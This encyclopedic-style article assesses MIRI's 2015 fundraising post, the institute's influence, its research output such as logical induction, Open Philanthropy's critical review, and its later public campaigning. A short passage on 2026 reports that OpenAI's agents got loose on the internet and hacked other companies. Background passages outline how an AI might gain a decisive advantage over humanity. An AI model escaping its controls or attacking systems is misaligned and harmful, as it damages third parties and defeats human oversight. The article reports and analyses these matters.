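# MIRI's 2015 post "Assessing our past and potential impact"

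## The post, its author and its argument

*Assessing our past and potential impact* is a blog post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, published on 10 August 2015. MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially ones smarter than humans, pursue what people intend. Rob Bensinger, the institute's outreach coordinator, wrote the post during a fundraising drive, for donors who accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous but did not see why they should give to MIRI in particular. He pointed to MIRI's influence on how other people thought about AI, its papers, and how few others were doing the same work.

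### MIRI in the summer of 2015

MIRI was fifteen years old by then, but technical research had been its main business for only about two of those years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it had spent much of the time since drawing attention to the prospect of smarter-than-human AI. It held a conference called the Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its staff also wrote about rationality and did some forecasting. In December 2012 a separate organisation, Singularity University, acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with it. MIRI (2013) announced the new name in January. A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical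 research.

Luke Muehlhauser directed MIRI through that change. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (May 2015), Muehlhauser announced a move to the charity evaluator GiveWell. Nate Soares took over on 1 June with the board's unanimous support. Soares, who was fairly new to MIRI, recalled in *Introductions* (2015) attending a first MIRI workshop in December 2013 while still working at Google. Soares also reported writing a dozen papers over the previous year, half of them as main author. Six of the dozen belonged to the technical agenda, a set of seven papers on MIRI's research problems. MIRI had prepared these papers for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI.

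Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016) lists only three MIRI researchers at the start of 2015: Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Soares. Patrick LaVictoire joined in March and Soares moved into management in June, so MIRI still had three when it began fundraising. Outside interest in alignment had jumped, and MIRI wanted to grow while that interest lasted. Soares wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that twelve months earlier fewer than five people had been working on alignment full-time. Since then, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference had brought the subject into mainstream discussion, and Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants.

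The summer fundraiser opened in mid-July and was planned to last six weeks. MIRI (2015) published five targets and described what it would do on reaching each. This replaced its usual format, in which large donors matched other people's gifts.

| Target | What MIRI planned to do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continue all current work with a year's money in reserve, and add one to three researchers |
| $500,000 | Grow to about ten core researchers, and hire one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science |
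| $1.5 million | Recruit mathematicians from beyond the circle already interested in MIRI, with more competitive job offers |
| $3 million | Strengthen basic operations, run specialised conferences and programming tournaments, and build up reserves |
| $6 million | Set up further research teams to attack alignment from different angles |

The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, Soares (2015) reported in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* after it closed. (A first count in MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) was slightly lower, and Bourgon's later figure is $54 higher.) It was MIRI's largest fundraiser to that point, and the total was considerable for an organisation whose annual budget GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put at about $1 million. The drive passed its $500,000 target but fell far short of the next one. Building the team of about ten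 took longer than raising the money. Bourgon counted six researchers at the end of 2015 and wrote that MIRI then held back on hiring for half a year while the newcomers settled in.

### Who wrote it

Bensinger wrote the post, which appears in the archive of his posts on MIRI's blog. Readers often credit it to Soares, who was the public face of the fundraiser and wrote several of the essays that went with it. But the post refers to Soares in the third person, starting with the promise that "later this week, Nate plans to post a response" to one of the donors' questions. Writing the post also fit Bensinger's job. He had introduced himself to subscribers as Outreach Coordinator in the *July 2015 Newsletter*, and the fundraiser announcement asked donors to email their questions to "rob".

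One likely source of the confusion is a newsletter item from that September, which survives in the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI News* (2015). Its unnamed writer says that "Nate Soares and I" wrote the series, and lists this post as part of it. The "I" is probably Bensinger, who signed the October item, but the September item names only Soares. MIRI has since added two short updates to the post, which is why a text from August 2015 mentions a workshop held in 2016.

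### What the donors asked

Bensinger was replying to two people who had read a new FAQ on MIRI's site and MIRI's fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to decide where to give.

Maxwell Fritz, a quantitative trader, accepted that AI was a real concern but had "no idea whether MIRI are the right people to work on it", or whether their approach was the right one. Fritz divided potential donors into those who could judge MIRI's work for themselves and those who, like Fritz, lacked the expertise. The second group, Fritz wrote, needed to see corroboration from impressive people with no ties to the institute. Fritz said that MIRI's appeals tended to quote famous people on the dangers of AI, when what mattered was whether those people believed in MIRI. Fritz also asked why, if they did and some of them were very rich, MIRI was not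 already overflowing with money.

Tristan Tager, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to know what MIRI had achieved and why it was useful. Tager found the technical agenda vague. Tager also thought the papers behind it were too hard for non-academics, and that academics would distrust them because MIRI had published them itself without peer review. Tager's bigger question was what MIRI would do that Google wouldn't, since Google had money, excellent programmers, several newly bought AI companies and an AI ethics board.

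Bensinger left the comparison with Google to Soares, who answered it four days later in *What Sets MIRI Apart?*. Bensinger drew three questions from the rest. The first was how non-specialists can assess MIRI's research agenda and general competence, and the second was which accomplishments should count as measures of past and future success. The third was why MIRI still had a funding gap, a shortfall between the money it had and the money it said it could use well, if so many people now took the cause seriously. He answered the third briefly, saying that large funders are slow and that the grants MIRI had just won did not cover its plans.

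### The argument

Bensinger never set the whole case out step by step. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. Advanced AI is an important point of leverage on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster.
2. Useful theoretical work on alignment is possible now, before anyone knows how such AI will be built.
3. Hardly anyone else is doing that work.
4. MIRI's record shows that it can contribute.
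5. Money given now does more than money given later.

A donor who wants to reduce the risk from AI should therefore give to MIRI, and give soon.

In the post, Bensinger argued at any length only for the claims about MIRI's record and the lack of other groups. For the remaining claims, he mostly referred readers elsewhere.

Bensinger took the case for AI as a point of leverage from Soares, who argued in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) that humans have a general ability to solve problems, that machines could come to have far more of it, that the decisions of such machines would shape the future, and that the outcome would not be good by default. A system built to pursue a goal will pursue it as programmed, even if it understands that its makers wanted something else. Soares was least certain that an AI system could gain a decisive advantage over humanity as a whole, but still expected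 that it could. Fritz had already granted that AI was a real concern, so relying on Soares here did little to weaken Bensinger's argument.

He also borrowed the argument that theory could usefully start in 2015 from Soares (2015), *MIRI's Approach*. *MIRI's Approach* separates open problems that people could already solve with unlimited computing power, which Soares later called Class 1, from those that nobody yet knows how to solve even in principle, which he called Class 2. Chess moved from Class 2 to Class 1. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it could search every line of play, and practical programs needed another forty-six years to beat the world champion. Soares thought alignment still lacked an equivalent of Shannon's paper. Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants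 it to fill the universe with diamond. The known brute-force methods can find actions that raise a score, but they treat the world as a sealed box that outputs the score. A program that made diamond would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and keep track of them even after learning that atoms are made of smaller things. Nobody knew how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power.

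MIRI therefore looked for problems that would remain unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler". It kept those that mathematicians could work on today, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve along the way, and that people could not safely leave to a machine. Soares said these filters were usually uncontroversial, and that the controversial part was the belief that solving the resulting problems would help make AI safer whatever its eventual design. Fritz had expressed a very close doubt by asking whether MIRI's approach was the right one, and Bensinger's post offers little more than a link in response.

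Bensinger relied on MIRI's *Why Now Matters*, published three weeks earlier, to argue that giving was urgent. It gives two reasons. Big funders would probably enter the field within five years, after which a small donor's gift would count for less. Researchers also had not yet agreed on how to approach alignment, so a group that grew early could help set the field's direction. The post roughly estimates that $10 million then would very likely be preferable to $20 million five years later.

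Bensinger sorted MIRI's record into writing up the most important alignment problems, beginning work on them, and getting people interested. He based his measure of future success partly on Soares's division of problems into those nobody can solve even in principle and those that lack only practical methods. Large-scale progress would mean moving important, neglected problems from the first class to the second, as judged by "MIRI researchers and the larger AI community". Nearer goals were to deliver on the fundraising targets and to publish a few good papers in elite venues. An outsider can check the venues and the targets, but it is much harder to check whether a problem has changed class, and MIRI's own staff would be among the judges.

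### What Bensinger conceded

Bensinger acknowledged that two of the premises are in tension. Each contribution can matter more in a nearly empty field, but such a field also has few authorities who can tell a donor whether the work is any good. A donor commenting on the LessWrong copy of *MIRI fundraiser: why now matters* could not judge the quality of MIRI's research and was inclined to give more once mainstream AI researchers were closer to it, "but by then donations will have less impact".

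Bensinger did not expect the evidence to convince MIRI's most sceptical potential donors. He thought authoritative outside verdicts would probably have "to wait a year or two", because academia is slow and many computer scientists had known of the subject for only a few months. He advised anyone who wanted a detailed independent assessment to wait for the wider academic community to respond. He added that MIRI was looking into asking independent researchers for public reviews, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy did review MIRI's research in 2016. He then made his case to donors who were willing to give without a close scholarly evaluation.

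The post is a fairly candid fundraising text, but its purpose affected Bensinger's choice of evidence. He needed facts that a non-specialist could take in quickly, so he cited publication venues, a leading textbook and well-known names. These facts show that serious people had noticed MIRI, but they are much weaker evidence on whether its theorems would help anyone build a safe machine. They also don't quite meet Fritz's request for unaffiliated sources. Among the people he credits with popularising AI safety, Bensinger names Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and he notes that all four were MIRI advisors. The post also doesn't account for what MIRI's earlier budgets had bought or which of its past projects had come to nothing, which a neutral assessor would have asked about.

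MIRI's record is also hard to use as a forecast, because much of the influence Bensinger describes grew out of Yudkowsky's early writing and MIRI's years of outreach. Success at those is only weak evidence of ability in mathematics, the work donors were mainly paying for in 2015. Soares did not make this distinction that December when he announced MIRI's winter fundraiser. He cited Bensinger's post to support his statement that MIRI had already had "a significant influence" on the debate about AI's long-run outcomes, and gave this as a reason to expect progress on the technical problems.

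The post runs together MIRI's research output, its influence and its counterfactual impact, which a fair judgment of its record has to keep apart. Research output is the papers and results MIRI produced, judged by their quality and their use for alignment. Influence is any change in what other people believe, discuss or work on that is traceable to MIRI. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without MIRI. A good paper may influence nobody, and an idea that spread from MIRI might have spread from somewhere else a year or two later. Bensinger made counterfactual claims, though he never used the word. He credited early donors with getting MIRI as far as it had come, and he explained that MIRI avoided safety research on present-day AI systems partly because such work was "more likely to occur regardless of our efforts".

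## Influence on the discussion of AI risk

Bensinger advised non-specialists who wanted to judge MIRI to look at its publications and at how prominently scholars discussed its ideas. His post offers several pieces of evidence of this discussion, some much stronger than others. A donor would most want to know whose minds MIRI had changed, but an author can cite an argument without accepting it, and a famous scientist can endorse a cause after hearing about it from someone else.

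### The evidence in the post

Bensinger credited Yudkowsky and Bostrom with much of the early work developing and popularising ideas about the risk from smarter-than-human AI. He noted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook, both prominently cite Yudkowsky's ideas.

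The textbook introduced students to Yudkowsky's argument years before the subject became respectable. Few of them seem to have acted on it, since Soares counted few people in the field in mid-2014. Bostrom's book probably had more influence. Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were soon citing it, so they got any ideas Bostrom took from Yudkowsky second-hand. Their citations alone don't show how much Bostrom took.

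Early in 2014, Russell, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in *The Huffington Post* that "little serious research is devoted to these issues" outside a few small nonprofits, and they named MIRI as one of four. The mention is a sign that MIRI had some standing, but their main point was that the issues were neglected. They did not assess any institute's work, and one of the four institutes was Tegmark's own.

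Jaan Tallinn is the only person in the post who reports having learned from MIRI. Bensinger wrote that Tallinn cites MIRI as a key source for his views on AI risk. Tallinn later co-founded both the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

Of the four MIRI advisors Bensinger named, Russell comes closest to the unaffiliated witness Fritz wanted. According to Soares, Russell became an official research advisor only weeks before the post appeared, so his textbook and the 2014 article both predate the appointment. His interest in the subject more likely led to the role than the reverse.

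### Puerto Rico and Soares's account

Bensinger credited the more recent rise in interest to MIRI, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Tegmark and FLI, Russell, Tallinn and unnamed others. He did not say how much each had contributed.

A month earlier, in *An Astounding Year*, Soares had been more specific, placing the turning point at the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which Tegmark and the newly formed FLI organised. The guests included Russell, Musk, the presidents of two of the main AI associations and staff from Google DeepMind. Soares arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines are dangerous, but found that people quickly agreed there was work to do. The conference was followed by an open letter, a document on research priorities that cited MIRI's earlier work extensively, and then $10 million from Musk.

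MIRI received about $300,000 of that money, while Bostrom got $1.5 million for a new research centre. Soares still thought that "a sizable amount" of the momentum plausibly went back to early summits, exchanges on blogs, and early research and outreach. He wrote this while thanking long-standing donors, and he did not say which exchanges had led to which results. The only connection a reader can trace is through Tallinn. MIRI helped form his views, and he co-founded FLI, which held the conference.

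Soares had also taken questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that June. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA* (2015), he said MIRI's biggest success was playing "a pretty big role" in bringing long-term alignment to the world's attention. This was an outreach success, although MIRI was by then a research institute. For mistakes, he pointed to a 2012 critique by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. The lessons he listed were mostly about management, such as attacking the biggest constraint first and relying more on advice from people who had done something similar. He also planned more contact with mainstream academia. He gave FLI much of the credit for the past year's wave of interest and was unsure that it would last. He thought that over the next five years it could turn out to be a passing fad or bring in billions of dollars.

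### Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky

Bensinger had advised sceptical donors to wait for outside assessments. A year later, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *Holden Karnofsky*) published a major one, which used his post as a source. Open Philanthropy (2016) had strong reservations about MIRI's research but thought well of its early influence. Its staff knew of MIRI writing in depth about value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values, as early as 2001, and believed that very few others were paying the problem much attention then. They wrote that others had been warning about AI for longer, but that MIRI generally went into more detail on specific problems. Open Philanthropy's advisors and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI should get some money in recognition of this.

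The same reviewers also thought MIRI had done harm by often writing and speaking about value alignment in ways that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. In their view, some researchers had avoided safety work for fear of being associated with MIRI. The reviewers gave no examples and no estimate of how many people MIRI had put off, so the harm can't be weighed precisely against the good. But their technical advisors included working machine learning researchers, who were well placed to know what colleagues said about MIRI. Bensinger had instead blamed the field's resistance on the "winters" that followed earlier rounds of overpromising, which had left researchers uncomfortable with talk of general intelligence. Both explanations could be true, but only Open Philanthropy's makes MIRI partly responsible.

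Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, is an unusually well-documented case of someone who doubted MIRI's argument for years and was then persuaded. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled that when he first met the ideas in 2007, he found them fascinating but felt unqualified to judge them. He took the lack of impressive endorsements as the most important fact about MIRI, and assumed that the relevant experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. By 2012 he thought the main counterargument was that advanced AI might work as a "tool" that gives people information and leaves them to act on it, whereas MIRI seemed to assume an "agent" that pursues goals by itself.

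MIRI's advocacy did little to persuade Karnofsky. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting more people who worked on AI. He got the sense that their colleagues mostly ignored MIRI's concerns without concrete reasons to dismiss them. The reception of *Superintelligence* then influenced him more than anything else. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though put "more clearly and carefully". He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools.

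Reports from Puerto Rico persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He also learned more about machine learning, which made agents look easier to build than he had assumed. MIRI did get some credit for running itself better.

If Karnofsky was right about the overlap, MIRI had the argument years before it caught on, but he needed Bostrom's book and Russell's agreement before he believed it. Maxwell Fritz asked for corroboration from impressive outsiders. Karnofsky had applied much the same test and concluded that it had misled him, because no academic field covered the subject and nobody clearly qualified as an expert. His conclusion was about AI risk in general and did not make him trust MIRI's technical work. He was one of the three people whose opinions the sceptical 2016 review mainly expressed.

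### What drew people into the work

A survey that Open Philanthropy ran in autumn 2020 gives a broader view than Karnofsky's alone. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose described 217 respondents, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-run future, which includes AI safety. Only people Open Philanthropy invited could take the survey, and it chose most of them because it or its advisors expected their careers to do a lot of good. In Open Philanthropy's account of the method, Rose guessed that the median respondent spent about three hours on the survey. Leaders of several organisations it covered, including MIRI, had commented on the design.

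Respondents described in their own words what had most increased the good they could expect to do, then rated 34 organisations, writings and discussion venues. Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points, from minus 10 for a large hindrance to plus 10 for a large help, and compared the totals with three other measures.

The top group of influences included the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, along with FHI, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and local effective altruism groups. A second group, which did well on only some measures, consisted of OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). MIRI itself was in neither group, but Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and MIRI gave CFAR substantial early support. No influence on the list got more than 10% of the points, so Yudkowsky's writing was one important route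 into the work among several.

The survey probably understates MIRI's early influence. Most of the effects it captured seem to have happened between 2015 and 2018, after the Singularity Summits and much of Yudkowsky's best-known blogging. It also misses people whom MIRI repelled, because they would not have become respondents. Even respondents tended to react negatively more often to influences associated with the rationality community around LessWrong than to other influences, which fits Open Philanthropy's 2016 complaint.

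People are not very reliable on such questions either. When Rose looked closely at fifty people's answers, about a fifth of them had contradicted themselves on which influence had helped them most.

Rose also asked how respondents had first met these ideas. Open Philanthropy reported that the most common answer, at about a quarter, was a friend, partner or relative, and that no individual came up more than twice. The median year of first contact was 2015. Interviews with eleven AI safety researchers, written up in *How to become an AI safety researcher*, gave similar results. *Superintelligence* was one of the main books on the subject when they became interested, and many had attended early-career programmes run by MIRI, FHI or a Berkeley research centre.

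### The return to public campaigning

MIRI has since gone back to outreach, and it now describes its past differently. In a December 2025 appeal, MIRI (2025) said its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research. Bensinger wrote in 2015 that MIRI had "primarily worked on movement growth", with some forecasting, before pivoting to research "in recent years".

Bensinger's version fits the record better. Open Philanthropy also understood that MIRI had spent several years mainly on communicating the problem, and dated the switch to 2013. The newer version has some basis in MIRI's original aims. Until 2006, MIRI's tax filings gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and in 2001 it released a long technical text, *Creating Friendly AI*. But much of MIRI's influence came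 from the outreach years, which the newer version leaves out.

MIRI's return to outreach was visible by December 2023, when Malo Bourgon, by then its chief executive, took part in a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". According to press coverage, Senator Chuck Schumer opened the forum by asking each of the seventeen participants for their probability of doom. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI planned to pursue policy, communications and research, but expected the first two to take priority.

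The main product of the new strategy is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop its development. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. It received advance praise from people including the security expert Bruce Schneier, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the economist Ben Bernanke. These endorsers look much more independent of MIRI than the four advisors Bensinger named in 2015. However, most are not AI researchers, and some may have recommended the book without accepting its conclusion.

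According to MIRI, journalists either called the book a must-read or dismissed it. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, featured Soares in the first episode of a relaunched podcast. In that episode, *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed the case for international action. One commenter on MIRI's appeal, drawing on Clara Collier's critical review in *Asterisk Magazine*, objected that Yudkowsky had never explained when or why he stopped thinking that symbolic AI, built from explicit rules, was more likely than deep learning to lead to general intelligence.

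The book's effect is harder to judge. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had called it valuable to their thinking, but acknowledged that it did not yet know how far this would lead to action. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

The campaign has produced one direct measurement. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book that March. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 and raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went on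 largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but that overstates the change, because people chose from broad bands and the median moved up by one. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers moved most:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
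| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is decent evidence that Soares can change a willing audience's views within an hour, but poor evidence of any larger effect. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the AI researchers in a 2023 survey, whose median answer to a similar question was 5%. There was no control group or follow-up, and the speaker was an author of the study. The drop among experts is based on only two people.

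MIRI had little other evidence. In its December 2025 appeal, it said it still needed a staff member to measure which communications and arguments worked. When a commenter asked which past projects had been successes and how MIRI could tell, an employee replied in a personal capacity that the book "feels like a slam dunk".

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 195 of the fundraiser's roughly 350 donors were new, though returning donors gave 62% of the money. The fundraiser raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, short of its $6 million goal. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune financed Open Philanthropy, then gave another $10 million.

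By autumn 2026, MIRI was saying that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It linked this to a resignation from Anthropic, calls for a possible slowdown from AI executives and over a thousand employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems. That summer, OpenAI's agents had got loose on the internet and hacked other companies. Events like these would have alarmed people who had never heard of the book, so MIRI can't simply be credited with the rise in concern.

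The argument has become a normal subject of public debate. In September the news site Zeteo paired Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) with an opposing piece by the technology critic Paris Marx. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball rejects the whole story as one imposed by the AI industry and calls for people to challenge it. If Ball means that the industry originated the story, that is hard to reconcile with MIRI's writing from 2001, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, although many people now hear the warning from those companies' leaders.

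MIRI is also trying to reach people who don't already share its fears. Its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes the wider range will attract these readers.

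## Research output and how to judge it

Bensinger counted seven peer-reviewed papers from MIRI since Soares and Fallenstein had joined in early 2014. He did not list them together, but the post on MIRI's blog mentions seven that appear to make up the count:

| Research problem | What the paper covers | Venue given in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How an ideal agent should choose | AGI-15 |
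| Decision theory | Related results | AAAI-14 |
| Vingean reflection | Self-reference in systems that improve themselves | AGI-14 |
| Vingean reflection | Self-referential reasoning in a theorem prover, a program that builds and checks proofs | ITP 2015 |
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | Ideal prediction by a reasoner that is part of the world it predicts | AGI-15 |
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | A foundation for game theory among equally powerful reasoners | LORI-V |
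| Corrigibility | Agents that let people correct them or switch them off | AAAI-15 |

Vingean reflection is MIRI's name for the problem of how a system can trust a successor too clever for it to predict in detail.

Only two of the seven papers in the technical agenda are on this list: the one on corrigibility and a shortened version of the one on decision theory. The other five are an overview and one paper each on logical uncertainty, world-models, Vingean reflection and value learning (how a machine could learn what people want). The overview was due to appear in a Springer anthology. MIRI did not submit the other four for review because they were mostly explanation, with few new results. It submitted related results instead, except on value learning, where it had none.

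Tristan Tager had complained about MIRI's self-publishing, and Bensinger gave two reasons for the practice. MIRI had wanted the agenda out in time for people at the Puerto Rico conference to read and cite it. Journals and conferences had also rejected MIRI papers more than once, with comments that the results were interesting but the AI motivation was too strange, so MIRI had begun submitting stripped-down versions and posting the full ones online.

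The post makes one of the venues seem more prestigious than it was. Bensinger wrote that MIRI had presented "Corrigibility" at AAAI-15, "a leading academic conference in AI". The fundraiser announcement from the same summer mentions an AAAI workshop, and Malo Bourgon confirmed in his review of the year that it was the Ethics and Artificial Intelligence Workshop. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, so the difference would have mattered to a donor who judged MIRI by its venues.

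Bensinger's nearer-term measure of success was a few good papers in elite venues. In 2016 MIRI could point to two, which its researchers and associates had co-written for the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, though Stuart Armstrong, a lead author of one, worked mainly at FHI. When a sceptical donor pressed Bensinger on this measure on MIRI's fundraising thread that autumn, he played it down. He replied that MIRI planned more papers of this kind, but that the advantage of a nonprofit was that it could do work that academia's "publish-or-perish incentives" discouraged. This is a reasonable defence of doing unusual research, but it leaves outsiders more dependent on the measure they can't easily check, whether a problem has moved from Class 2 to Class 1.

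### Logical induction

MIRI's best candidate for such a move is its work on logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7, but standard probability theory forbids this. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, and a true mathematical statement follows from any other, including 1 + 1 = 2. So if the digit is a 7, an ideal reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

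This matters for an AI system that has to predict what a computer program will do without running it, especially when the program is its own code. In his *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Soares wrote that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He still expected any general AI to reason under such limits, and thought a theory of how to do so well would help engineers understand what they had built.

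In 2015 MIRI split the problem into two requirements. Probabilities should be consistent with known logical relations, so that the probabilities of "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 7" never add up to more than 100%. They should also fit observed patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π expects 3 and 8 equally often. MIRI found a method for each requirement, but the two methods seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant, whom MIRI had hired that December, then thought of a way to meet both requirements, reportedly while walking to work.

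*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Every day the reasoner posts new prices, and a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. Traders are programs that buy and sell at the posted prices. Each trader computes its orders for day *n* in polynomial time, which means roughly that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

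A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed bound. Winnings and losses are possible if they occur under some assignment of true and false that is consistent with what the theorem prover has shown so far. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

A great deal follows from this one condition. Suppose the price of some statement swung forever between 40 and 60 cents. A trader who bought one share at 40, sold it at 60 and repeated this would make 20 cents a cycle and never risk more than a dollar. That would be exploitation, so the price must eventually settle. Similar arguments give the other guarantees:

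- Once prices have settled, they obey the ordinary laws of probability.
- If a fast program can generate a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to price each new one near $1, often long before the theorem prover reaches it.
- If nobody can predict the late digits of π quickly, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- The reasoner learns what its own prices are, and it copes with paradoxes. For a statement that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents", the price approaches 50 cents.

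Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor exists, by describing how to build one. They list every polynomial-time trader, give each a budget, and pool them into one large trading firm in which traders further down the list carry less weight. Each day the reasoner searches for prices at which the firm's trades would gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*, and since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, it can never make more than a dollar in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

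None of this gives a usable method, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds prices by a brute-force search through all the candidates, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. They proved that part of this is unavoidable, since no program can calculate, for every statement and every price below $1, a day by which the statement must trade above that price if it is provable. With such a program, one could search for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. One of the two would always turn up, because the price of an unprovable statement settles somewhere below $1. That would be a general test of which statements are provable, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no such test exists.

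That is close to what Soares meant by Class 1, a problem that has an answer in principle but no practical method. In a question-and-answer session that MIRI (2016) held for donors in October, he described the result as serious progress on two, maybe three, of the five big open problems he had named a year earlier. He had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any one of them within five years.

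The move was incomplete, though. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, offers only a "partial solution". A logical inductor doesn't make decisions or choose what to think about. It is also unclear whether a logical inductor reasons well about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and MIRI's work on decision theory needs such reasoning. Moving a problem to a different class also doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Whether logical induction helps with alignment depends on whether people can use the theory to design or check real systems, which can't be determined from the theorems.

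### Open Philanthropy's review

For its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. Four were on logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's theorem-prover paper from ITP 2015.

Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four written results, with two advisors reading each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

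They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research they might fund. Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception. Gödel's theorems prevent the kind of logical system it studies from proving its own consistency, which makes it hard for one system to trust another that reasons the same way. Fallenstein and Kumar built an endless chain of systems, each trusting the next, inside a working theorem prover. The paper's outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done this, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried it on a self-updating program, the case that motivated the work.

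Open Philanthropy described the total output as comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and added that a supervised student would be substantially more productive. This comparison came from a conversation among advisors and is not a measurement. The sample was also small and leaned towards newer staff. Open Philanthropy had asked for this emphasis, partly to see what an extra hire might contribute and partly because Christiano had worked with MIRI on some of its older papers.

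The most important gap in the review was logical induction, the fifth result. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, from an in-person presentation, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. The review is therefore weak evidence about MIRI's best work, though it is decent evidence about its ordinary output.

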